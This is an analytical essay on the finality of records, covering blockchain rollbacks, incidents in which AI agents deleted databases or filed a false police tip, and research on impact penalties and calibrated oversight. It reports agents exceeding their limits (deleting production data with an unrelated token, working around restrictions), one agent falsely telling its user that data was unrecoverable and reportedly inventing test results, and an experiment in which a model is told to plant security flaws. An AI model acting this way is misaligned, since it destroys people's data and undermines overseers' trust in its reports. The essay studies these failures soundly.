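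Cetus then asked for a vote on recovering the money. According to Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025), validators with 90.9 per cent of the stake voted for an upgrade that would move the frozen funds without the hackers' signatures. A wallet controlled by several keyholders would hold the money until users could get it back. Jakobson, in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, compared this to the DAO vote, although Sui did not split into two chains.

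The validators of Cronos, a blockchain closely tied to the exchange Crypto.com, went further in August 2026. An attacker had driven up the price of a little-traded token and used it as collateral to borrow 120.4 million dollars from Tectonic, a lending service. According to The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026), the validators halted the network and restored it to the last block before the attack. This discarded 10,961 blocks, or nearly two hours of history, and reversed about 111.2 million dollars of the loss. The rollback could not recover the other 9.19 million, which had already left Cronos.

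Unlike the DAO fork, the rollback overwrote existing records. It removed every transaction from those two hours, including those unrelated to the attack. More than a week later, Cronos was still working with exchanges and other platforms whose records no longer matched the chain, much as the bank's copy of the supplier's ledger no longer matched the original.

Cronos Network (2026) announced that the chain had restarted from block 90,896,189, a number that had belonged to one of the discarded blocks. An agent that had saved only this number as its payment receipt would now find a different block there. It should also save the block and transaction hashes, and check after any halt that both are still on the chain.

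### What makes an override legitimate

Some blockchains have prepared for such emergencies. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, cite a scan of 166 blockchains in which 16 could already freeze funds and another 19 could add the ability with minor changes. To judge when people should use these powers, they draw on constitutional rules for states of emergency, under which an emergency power should have a basis in existing law, be a last resort, do no more than the emergency requires, and aim to restore normal conditions.

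The DAO fork does badly on the first of these, because Ethereum had no agreed procedure for taking back ether. Sui's validators could already block an account, but they needed new code to move the money in it.

Both limited the damage to other people better than Cronos did, because they changed only the accounts involved. A shop that shipped goods in return for a payment during the two hours that Cronos discarded may have lost both the goods and the payment. Cronos said it had weighed the finality users expect against the funds at risk, and that restarting without the rollback would have left the borrowed assets with the attacker. This leaves out a third option, moving only the attacker's balances, as on Sui. That might have taken longer, because the attacker had borrowed from nine separate markets.

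Elem and Talmon studied 705 attacks and found that narrow interventions contained losses at least as well as broad ones, and slightly faster in the median case. This is some evidence for trying a narrow intervention first, but it doesn't show that one would have worked on Cronos. People probably choose narrow interventions more often when the attack is narrow.

Who decides also matters. Cronos described its halt as a "validator-consensus emergency action", but White notes in *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft* that Cronos has relatively few validators and that Crypto.com controls many of them. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of consent than agreement among independent validators would be. Ethereum's poll was small, but miners who disagreed with the fork could keep the old chain, and some did.

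A formal vote does not by itself make an override legitimate either. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* describes someone who spent 20,200 dollars on voting tokens for a nearly abandoned blockchain, enough to pass a vote that gave the buyer control of two applications holding 9.5 million dollars. The vote followed the system's own rules, yet validators of a connected blockchain, Cosmos Hub, paused it for about a day and moved some of the proceeds out of the buyer's wallet. An override therefore has a much better claim to legitimacy if the people who could lose money from it have a real say, and if those who disagree can leave or appeal.

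An agent that maintains a validator's computer could face this problem as a routine request. Blocking the attacker on Sui took only a change to a configuration file, which an agent could make in seconds. An agent asked to add an account to a block list should find out who decided to block it and under what rule. It should then leave the choice to the person responsible for the validator, who also acts for everyone who has entrusted it with their stake.

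## Agents that deleted or filed records, 2025–2026

Most companies keep their data in ordinary databases, where a single command can delete years of entries. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's live database, and in April 2026 another agent did the same to PocketOS, a small software company. That July, an agent that Anthropic was testing filed an invented tip with the Philadelphia police. In October, press reports blamed an agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster found that a person had done it.

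After each database deletion, the owner asked the agent to explain itself, and reporters quoted the answer as a confession. Such answers are weak evidence of why the agents acted, because a language model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other reply, by continuing the text of the conversation, and it usually has no record of its reasons beyond that text. If an answer quotes a rule, anyone can check whether that rule was in the agent's instructions, but the answer can't establish why the agent broke it.

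### Replit: a freeze declared in words

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he was trying out "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and an agent writes it. He still seemed positive about Replit's agent at the end of the eighth day, according to Tom's Hardware. On the ninth day he discovered that it had deleted his live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

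Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning that the agent should change nothing in the running system. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The system's state was therefore final until he lifted the freeze, which only he could do. But he had imposed the freeze only by instructing the agent, and the database still accepted the agent's commands.

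Lemkin also had some warning. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces a post in which he described going back to Replit "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". By then he had good reason to remove the agent's access to the live data instead of repeating the instruction.

The agent had received the freeze instruction, several times by Lemkin's account. The instruction may no longer have been in the model's input when it deleted the data, because a session that runs for days can exceed the amount of text a model can process at once. A log of the model's exact input at that moment would settle the question. The agent's apology doesn't settle it, because the agent was answering a leading question. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin asked whether it had wiped the database during the freeze and without his permission, so the agent could have agreed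 without remembering any of it. There is even less evidence for its statement that it had "panicked".

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. Vanlightly, a software engineer, notes that Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered his data. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature, which returns an app to an earlier checkpoint and reverses "any database changes" made since. The agent could have looked this up. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have lost the data permanently even though the deletion was reversible.

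The guide also mentions that a rollback discards the agent's conversation. The conversation is the best evidence of what the agent was told and did, so anyone in Lemkin's position should save a copy before restoring anything. Lemkin had posted screenshots of parts of his. AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* adds that the agent reportedly made up test results and data, which is another reason to keep the original logs.

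Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company introduced fixes, including separate databases for development and live use. This separation means an agent can damage the development database during a freeze without affecting the data that customers rely on.

### PocketOS: a token from an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent had deleted the production database its customers use, along with the backups stored beside it. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did this in nine seconds with a single request to Railway, which hosted the data.

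The agent had been doing a routine job in staging, a test copy of the system, when a credential failed to match. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of storage similar to a disk. Deleting it required a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. The agent searched the files it could read and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web addresses, but Railway's system let anyone who held it perform any operation, in staging or in production. Railway also kept a volume's backups inside the volume, so the request that deleted the volume deleted its backups too.

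Other accounts describe the agent's access differently. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that PocketOS allowed the agent to operate with production-level access, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to a decision to give an agent access to production code. Crane's account is more specific and probably right. He says somebody left a token where the agent could find it, and nobody decided to give the agent production access. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* reports that the company hadn't realised how much the token could do. Railway later changed its software so that deletions take effect after a delay, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. That also fits Crane's account, since the change makes sense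 if the deletion went through Railway's own interface. The agent destroyed data, but PocketOS still had its code.

The agent had several reasons to stop. The failed credential meant that it lacked access to something, and the token was outside the files for its task. In its written explanation, the agent also listed rules against destructive actions and admitted that it had guessed instead of checking. If that is accurate, it never looked up which environment the volume belonged to, so it may not have known that it was deleting live data. The Verge advises readers to take such details "with a grain of salt" because they come from the chatbot. The request to Railway is much better documented than the reasons for it. The request would have been unauthorised even if the volume had held only test data, because nobody had asked the agent to delete storage.

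Crane wrote the post when the outage was recent and the data seemed lost. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours. Railway later reported that it had recovered the data, so it must still have had a copy, or a way to rebuild one, somewhere the agent's request did not reach. PocketOS needed Railway's help to restore the data, much as Citibank needed help from the lenders' banks once its wires had settled.

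Restoring the data also did not make up for the day the rental companies had lost. Suppose one of them hired out a car during the outage and wrote the booking on paper. The restored database would show that car as available, and staff would have to add the booking before someone else reserved the car.

### The television season: a deletion without an agent

On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to a server and that the agent had deleted the fully edited season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show. Örn (2026) reported the same day, in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, that the broadcaster TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it did not know of any involvement by AI. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the claim as disputed that afternoon.

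*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and concluded that the cause was human error and that no AI was involved. The first version kept circulating. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gives TV4's explanation under the headline, then tells the story as if an agent had done it. TV4's finding is open to question because the company has an interest in how the public sees its productions. But the finding comes from a named executive after an investigation, and nobody has published comparable evidence that an agent was responsible.

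In both accounts, the show was deleted after editors had finished it. It was due to premiere on 22 November. A finished cut is final in practice because schedulers and publicists begin to plan around it, although no law prevents an editor from changing a scene. Whoever deleted the show presumably had ordinary access to the server.

TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said that the backup had failed. With a working backup, staff could have restored the season and kept the premiere date. But only the raw footage was left, so the editors had to cut the whole season again, which pushed the launch into 2027. *Aftonbladet*'s sources put the lost work at hundreds of days. The new version will also differ from the old one, because the editors will have to make thousands of small choices again and will make some of them differently.

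As a backup, the raw footage protected only the filming. Anyone who relies on backups needs to know which stage of the work those backups can restore, and to test them by restoring something before an emergency.

### Philadelphia: an entry in someone else's record

In the fourth incident, the agent submitted a form rather than deleting anything. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the model reached a page about an unsolved homicide on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips. It filled in and submitted the page's witness form.

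Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street where the killing took place, but the page contained no description of the killer. The model also asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty.

We can tell some of what the agent saw without asking it, because the tip mentions a street named on the page. The model very probably had the signs of ownership in front of it too, since the page was about a real killing and invited people with information to come forward. It apparently failed to treat the form as a channel into a police record. Anthropic says the model "appears to have only been producing example content for the task", but that this view may change with further analysis. The explanation seems plausible,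 because the model had been told to make up tasks and complete them. It makes little difference to the police department, because a detective reading the tip could not tell example content from a witness's statement.

The test instructions prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. The word "destructive" more naturally suggests deleting or breaking something, and the false murder tip only added a few sentences, though a reader could argue that it was destructive too. Adding an entry is safer than overwriting one only if the entry is true and the person adding it has the standing to do so.

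The police tip form required no password because the police want strangers to send tips, and no permission setting on their side could have admitted witnesses and excluded the model. Anthropic's test gave the model a live internet connection and the ability to press "submit". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions another case in which an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped first.

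Recovery took almost three months, mostly because Anthropic did not discover the tip in its own logs until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to press accounts, or 8 October, according to a note in the company's report. The police, who had not known about the tip, searched the site's records, found it marked as spam, and confirmed that the system had never forwarded it to investigators. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives a slightly different account, in which the tip entered police records and the email announcing it went to spam. In either case, the spam filter, rather than any precaution by Anthropic, kept detectives from spending time on the tip.

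The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The delay mattered because only Anthropic could have connected the tip with its source, since the model had left no name and anonymous tips are normal on such a site. The model couldn't have fixed the mistake by itself. A sender can't normally withdraw a tip from a police database, and a second anonymous message asking the police to ignore the first would have seemed to come from a nervous witness. The right correction was for Anthropic to identify itself, give the time and wording of the submission, and let the police mark or remove the entry. Anthropic eventually did this, but an agent that realised what it had done could have alerted its operator the same night.

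### Permissions, backups or the model

A common reply is that these were failures of permissions and backups, and that the model only did what a careless employee or a faulty script might have done with the same access. Crane criticised both Railway's interface and Cursor's agent, and called the episode evidence of "systemic failures". For each incident, one can ask which control would have prevented or contained it, and what the agent could have done differently.

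| Incident | A control outside the model | A better choice by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Replit** | A live database that the agent cannot write to during a freeze. | Show Lemkin the change and wait. |
| **PocketOS** | A token that can change only web addresses, and backups stored elsewhere. | Report the failed credential and stop. |
| **Television season** | A backup that someone had tested. | None, since no agent was involved. |
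| **Philadelphia** | A test browser that cannot submit forms to real sites. | Fill in the form but leave it unsent, or pick another page. |

Several facts support the reply. Every row has an entry in the middle column, and the television season shows that people can do the same damage without AI. Such a control also works the same way with any model, and an engineer can test it in an afternoon. All the companies that changed something after these incidents changed controls. Replit separated its databases and Railway delayed deletions. Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations and said it had built tools that blocked every case in its report when it tried them. It also acknowledged that training alone is not enough, at least in the short term.

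But the reply holds only if an agent stays within the access it has been given, and the PocketOS agent did not. When it ran into a limit, it looked for another credential and used the first one that worked. A company that restricts most of its tokens can still lose data through one it overlooked. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) suggests that this was not an isolated event. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind it. In others, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in the report "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

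The PocketOS agent could delete the volume because it had a token, but its instructions gave it no permission (in Hohfeld's terms, no privilege) to do so. An employee who deleted data without permission would be in trouble even if the company's poor security had made it possible.

Permissions also do little to prevent false statements. No access setting would have stopped Replit's agent from telling Lemkin that his data was gone, and the Philadelphia form worked as the police intended. Anthropic could have kept the model off the live internet, but many agents have to submit forms to be useful. An agent that renews a company's business licence must be able to submit the renewal, so the company depends on it to enter true information and correctly identify whose record it is changing.

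Models also differ under the same conditions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarises one of Anthropic's system cards, the documents in which it reports safety tests. It gives destructive-action rates of 40 to 48 per cent for Opus 4.6, the PocketOS model, and 18 to 25 per cent for the newer Mythos Preview. The testers had written the opening of the model's response themselves, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use, but they show that the choice of model affects how often a weak permission leads to a loss.

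Poor instructions may also have contributed to the failures. According to a Korean summary of Anthropic's report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the company thinks it might have avoided some of them by stating the permitted actions and network limits more clearly. It adds that users give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so training and automatic filters have to cover what the instructions leave out. In the Philadelphia test, for example, adding "do not submit forms" to the list of prohibitions would still have left other gaps.

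On balance, operators should fix permissions first, as the permissions argument holds, but that does not excuse the model. Lemkin and Crane could not retrain the models they were using, but they could have kept live data out of reach and stored a copy elsewhere. The developers can change how often an agent ignores a freeze or uses a stray access token. If they don't, operators will have to avoid every mistake with access, and the PocketOS case shows that such a mistake can be very small.

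### Why these reports give no rate

These stories don't show how often agents damage records, because press reports don't include the number of times agents worked on live databases without incident. The reports also over-represent people with an audience. Lemkin and Crane both told their stories on X, while a company that restores a table from last night's backup has little reason to tell anyone.

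Any count of these incidents could be too low or too high. The Philadelphia tip would have stayed unknown if Anthropic had not searched its logs and published what it found, and a false entry that looks ordinary is much harder to notice than a missing database. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said that it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification". Some people probably counted the television season as an AI accident, although no agent was involved. Counting articles rather than incidents would inflate the total further, since the AI Incident Database links five reports to the single Replit deletion.

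## Impact measures applied to a ledger

After the deletions at Replit and PocketOS, the companies changed what an agent could access. Reinforcement learning researchers had already spent years on changing the agent's reward instead, so that it avoids damage nobody thought to forbid. Their main tool is an impact measure, a penalty that increases the more the agent's actions change the world or what the agent can still do in it. For the wrong invoice, the best-known impact measures favour silently overwriting it over adding a correcting entry, as does a simple test of reversibility.

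### The side-effects problem

An agent told to carry a box across a room may break a vase on the way, because its reward depends only on the box. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but would then need others for scratched tables and spilled paint. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for one penalty that would cover such side effects without listing them. At each step, the agent receives

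total reward = *r* − *β* · *d*(*s*; *b*)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state of the world after the agent's action, and *b* is the baseline state to compare it with. The deviation measure *d* gives the distance between *s* and *b*, and *β* sets how heavily that distance counts. The reward can still justify necessary damage, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, but saving a few seconds doesn't justify breaking a vase.

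Most of the difficulty is in choosing *b* and *d*. A simple choice is to penalize the agent if it can no longer get back to where it started. But then the penalty is the same for breaking one vase or a hundred, since the agent can't undo either. If a task requires even one irreversible act, any further ones add no penalty.

### Two measures of impact

Krakovna and colleagues' solution, relative reachability, measures how much the agent has reduced its access to every possible state:

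*d*(*s*; *b*) = (1/|*S*|) Σₓ max(*R*(*b*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

*S* is the set of all states the world could be in, |*S*| is the number of those states, and the sum runs over every state *x*. *R*(*s*; *x*) is the reachability of *x* from *s*, which runs from 0 (the agent can never get there) to 1 (it is already there). It is the expected value of *γ*ᴺ, where *N* is the number of steps the agent needs if it follows the best plan for reaching *x*, and *γ* is a discount factor no greater than 1. If *γ* is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. If *γ* is 1, distance doesn't matter, and *R* is the probability of ever reaching *x*. Because of the "max", only losses count, so gaining access to one state doesn't make up for losing another.

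The researchers tested the measure in gridworlds, which are simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a box blocked the way to the goal. The shortest route pushed the box into a corner, where it stayed stuck, and a slightly longer route pushed it to the side. The agent could not fully undo either push, because it ended up on the far side of the box. A penalty based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline was therefore the same for both routes, and the agent took the shorter one. With relative reachability, it took the longer one, because a box in a corner rules out many more arrangements than a box pushed to the side.

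Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a broader measure, attainable utility preservation (AUP). It uses a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent doesn't pursue but should remain able to pursue about as well as before:

PENALTY(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

In this formula *a* is an action and ∅ means doing nothing. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent could earn on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The agent maximises

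*r*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* · PENALTY(*s*, *a*) / SCALE(*s*)

where *λ* is a weight like *β*. SCALE(*s*) is the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), so the penalty is a proportion of what the agent could have achieved after doing nothing.

The auxiliary goals can be random. In a version of the box world, five random goals were enough to keep the box out of the corner. The idea is that many goals depend on the same things, so an agent that stays able to pursue a few of them will probably stay able to pursue the one its designer had in mind.

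AUP counts gains in ability as well as losses. In another gridworld, the agent faced shutdown after two steps and could reach its goal only by first disabling the off-switch. An AUP agent with a model of the world left the switch alone, because staying on would have greatly increased what it could achieve on almost any goal. A version that counted only losses disabled the switch. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later extended the method, using a single random auxiliary goal, to much larger worlds based on a simulation called Conway's Game of Life.

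### The wrong invoice as three states

Neither group tested its measure on a closed record, but the invoice is simple enough to work through by hand. This example is not from either paper. Suppose the ledger can be in one of three states. In P, the entry reads 1,000, as posted. In E, the agent has edited it in place to read 100. In C, the 1,000 is still there, with a correcting entry of minus 900 below it.

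Suppose also that the agent can change an edited figure back, but nobody can remove a correcting entry, and adding one locks the invoice. With P as the baseline and no discounting (*γ* = 1), the penalties are:

| State | States the agent can still reach | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **P** (as posted) | P, E, C | 0 |
| **E** (edited in place) | P, E, C | (0 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0 |
| **C** (correcting entry) | C | (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3 |

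The forbidden overwrite incurs no penalty, while the proper correction incurs a large one. If fixing the balance earns a task reward of 1 by either method, the overwrite scores 1 regardless of *β*, and the correction scores 1 − 2*β*/3. The agent therefore prefers the overwrite for any positive *β*, and raising *β* only widens the gap.

Discounting hardly changes the result. If *γ* is 0.99 and the agent would have to restore the old figure before adding a correcting entry, the penalty is about 0.007 for E and 0.66 for C, so C's penalty is still about a hundred times E's.

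AUP gives the same figures if its auxiliary goals are to reach P, E and C. After doing nothing or overwriting, the agent can still achieve all three, but after correcting it can achieve only one. PENALTY for the correction is therefore 2, SCALE is 3, and the ratio is again 2/3. With random goals, AUP still penalizes the correction but not the overwrite. Suppose each goal gives each state a random value between 0 and 1. From P or E, the agent can move to the best of the three states, which is worth 0.75 on average, but in C it is stuck with a value that averages 0.5.

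These formulas measure irreversibility and don't account for finality, so they score a lock that protects a correction as the same kind of loss as a box stuck in a corner.

### Baselines and payments

The choice of baseline makes little difference for the ledger, which stays in P unless the agent acts. It matters much more for payments, because a pending payment can become final while the agent does nothing.

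Suppose an agent is sorting receipts, and a colleague has sent a payment that will settle at five o'clock. Anyone with access can cancel it until then and send it again later. The payment can be pending, cancelled or settled, and once it has settled, the agent can't reach the other two states. If the baseline is the state in which the agent started work, the agent receives a penalty of 2/3 when the payment settles. The agent can avoid the penalty by cancelling the payment at 4:59, which keeps all three states within reach.

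Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. In their gridworld version, a conveyor belt carried sushi toward a customer who would eat it. Agents that used relative reachability or AUP with a starting-state baseline took the sushi off the belt, because eating it could not be undone.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) formally defines an incentive to interfere. An agent has this incentive if, without the task reward, some course of action would score better on the side-effects term than the default, such as doing nothing. The agent with the receipts has this incentive because it would cancel the payment even if it had no receipts to sort. The paper's method rewards an agent for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. This method also led the agent to take the sushi, until the researchers counted only tasks that would have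 been possible if the agent had done nothing.

That comparison uses an inaction baseline, the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. The colleague's payment settles in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized for it. But suppose the company tells the agent to pay a supplier, and the agent earns its reward when it sends the payment. The money would still be in the company's account if the agent had done nothing, so the penalty is 0 while the payment is pending and 2/3 at every step after it settles. The agent can do best by sending the payment, collecting its reward and cancelling the payment just before five.

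This is an example of offsetting. In the gridworld version, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke, and then put it back on the belt. Undiscounted relative reachability avoided this because it did not penalize the agent for moving a vase it could always put back. It would not prevent offsetting with the supplier, because the payment becomes irreversible at five.

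Turner and colleagues addressed offsetting with a stepwise baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. One step after the agent pays the supplier, the baseline includes the payment too, so cancelling it no longer brings the world closer to the baseline. To account for delayed effects, the designer simulates what would happen if the agent sent the payment and if it didn't, assuming in both cases that it does nothing afterwards. The agent then receives the penalty for settlement as soon as it sends the payment.

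The drawback appears when the payment is wrong. Suppose the agent realises at three o'clock that it has sent 894 million dollars too much, as Citibank did. It has already incurred the penalty and cancelling won't remove it, so relative reachability gives it no reason to cancel. AUP gives it a reason not to cancel, because the payment will settle if the agent does nothing, and cancelling would change that. In the 2020 paper's household example, an agent opens the front door to go to a store, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door is left open. With a stepwise baseline, the agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and gains nothing by closing it.

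Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend the inaction baseline, with a task reward that continues for as long as the task stays done. The agent would earn reward at every step in which the supplier has its money, and would lose that reward if it took the money back. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) raises three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh the penalty for real damage. Many tasks have no finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off.

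A compromise would be to allow undoing only for a short time. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that short-term undoing is often useful, while reversing old changes can severely harm people who have made decisions based on them. The law makes transactions final for a similar reason. But a time limit set as a fixed number of steps would be a poor substitute for the payment system's rules, which might allow cancellation for hours or only for seconds.

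Doing nothing can also be the wrong baseline. Lindner and colleagues note that if an agent is driving a car on a highway, inaction probably means a crash. If it runs the payroll, inaction leaves the staff unpaid. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the side-effects literature uses the baseline to measure impact, not to judge performance. An agent can therefore have no impact at all and still leave a customer with an incorrect bill for 1,000.

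### Adding history and legal status

An obvious fix is to include the ledger's history in the state. This adds two states: P′, in which the agent has edited the entry and then restored the 1,000, and C′, in which it has done both and then added a correcting entry.

| State | States the agent can still reach | Penalty, all states weighted equally | Penalty, all weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | P, E, P′, C, C′ | 0 | 0 |
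| **E** | E, P′, C′ | 2/5 | 1 |
| **C** | C | 4/5 | 0 |

The overwrite now carries a penalty, because the agent can never get back to an unedited ledger. But the penalty for the correction is still twice as large.

Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 that designers could weight some states more heavily than others, which means replacing 1/|*S*| with a separate weight for each state. The last column puts all the weight on C, the properly corrected ledger. The overwrite then gets a penalty of 1, because it makes C unreachable, and the correction gets a penalty of 0. More generally, the overwrite gets a larger penalty than the correction if the weight on C exceeds the combined weight of the three states with an edit in their history. Weights alone would not have been enough in the three-state version, because the overwrite made no state unreachable.

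The repair therefore works only after someone has decided that a clean correction matters and the ability to tamper does not. A designer who knows that could write the rule directly. Adding legal status to the state has the same limitation, because an "unauthorised" flag is only another difference between two states until someone gives it a weight.

An impact measure could, in principle, account for reliance on a record by having the agent simulate the effects of overwriting it. If the agent predicts that a bank will compare the altered ledger with its own copy and refuse further credit, the penalty rises because the agent can't reverse that refusal. But this requires a model of the world that includes the bank, since an agent that knows only about the database won't predict the refusal.

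Lindner and colleagues argue that no impact measure can avoid such value judgements. In their example, an agent running a chemical plant incurs a penalty for the mass of waste it releases, so it may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces more waste that is harmless. A ledger measure that counted changed rows would make a similar mistake by favouring an overwrite, which changes one row, over a reversal and a corrected entry, which add two.

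The choice of baseline also involves a value judgment. When privacy law requires a firm to erase a record, an inaction baseline counts the erasure as impact, even though keeping the record would break the law.

### Whose abilities count

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP and the future-tasks method protect the agent's own options. Finality mostly protects other people, such as the bank that lent against the invoice. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes agents that learn to consider the future welfare and agency of others in their environment.

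A designer could add an auditor's auxiliary goal of finding out what the ledger showed on the day of the loan. The auditor can do this in P and C but not in E. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the penalty is 1 for the overwrite and 0 for the correction, and the designer needs no extra states or weights. This seems the most promising repair, because it captures the reason for keeping the old entry.

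But the usual way of calculating *Q*ᵢ would undo it. That calculation assumes the agent itself pursues the auxiliary goal, and an agent that remembers the old figure could always write it back for the auditor to read. Without discounting, the penalty for the overwrite would be 0 again. The designer has to calculate instead what the auditor could achieve without the agent's help.

The designer also has to decide whose goals to include. Citibank and the Revlon lenders wanted opposite outcomes for the same $500 million, so protecting one side's options would have reduced the other's. An auditor's goal of reading old entries conflicts with a person's right to have a conviction expunged. The law has answers to these conflicts, but an agent can't derive them from a list of everyone's goals.

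### Learning the penalty from people

A designer could train the agent on people's judgements instead of choosing the weights by hand. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes work by Saisubramanian and colleagues in which an agent learns a penalty for side effects from feedback. For the ledger, accountants could mark the better action in each of several pairs. They would need to see each entry's full history as well as the balance.

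In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues doubted that an agent would learn a general rule from such feedback, and expected the result to depend on how varied the examples were. Examples from a single company would not be enough for closed records, because accounting systems differ in how they treat posted entries.

Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent ask a person for feedback whenever an action has a high penalty, instead of avoiding the action. With the three-state measure, however, the agent would ask before adding a correcting entry but overwrite the old entry without asking. The auditor's goal would fix this, because the overwrite would then have the high penalty.

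### Calibrating the penalty

Exact relative reachability requires a calculation for every pair of states, which is impossible for a company's computer systems. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that research on language-model agents has mostly approached harmful actions through evaluations. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted AUP to guide such agents while they work.

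They replaced the *Q*-values with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models, simple rules or anything else that gives a number. The penalty for an action is the difference between an overseer's score for that action and its score for a cautious baseline action, such as doing nothing, summed over all overseers. The agent picks the action that maximizes its own utility score minus *λ* times the penalty.

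They also replaced the fixed weight with one that changes after every decision:

*λ*ₜ₊₁ = *λ*ₜ + *η*(*ℓ*ₜ − *α*)

Here *ℓ*ₜ is the harm done by decision *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1, *α* is the rate of harm the operator will accept, and *η* is the step size. With *α* at 0.05 and *η* at 0.3, a harmful decision raises *λ* by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless decisions to cancel one harmful one.

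Overman and Bayati proved that the average harm over the first *n* decisions is at most

*α* + ((*λ̄* − *λ*₀)/*η* + 1)/*n*

where *λ*₀ is the starting weight and *λ̄* is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline. If (*λ̄* − *λ*₀)/*η* is 9 and the target is 5 per cent, the limit is 15 per cent after 100 decisions and 6 per cent after 1,000. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. It assumes that the baseline action is harmless and that the operator finds out how much harm each decision did.

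In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems, using different amounts of effort. The low-effort patch was the baseline. Half the time, on average, the researchers secretly told the model to plant a security flaw in the high-effort patch. Ten overseers, all running the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing four random files from the project.

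| How the system chose a patch | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always low effort | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Calibrated, target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Calibrated, target 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always high effort | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The calibration worked well, but at the 5 per cent target the system solved only slightly more problems than it would have by always choosing the low-effort patch. The 29 per cent figure for high effort is somewhat too high, though, because some of those solutions contained planted flaws.

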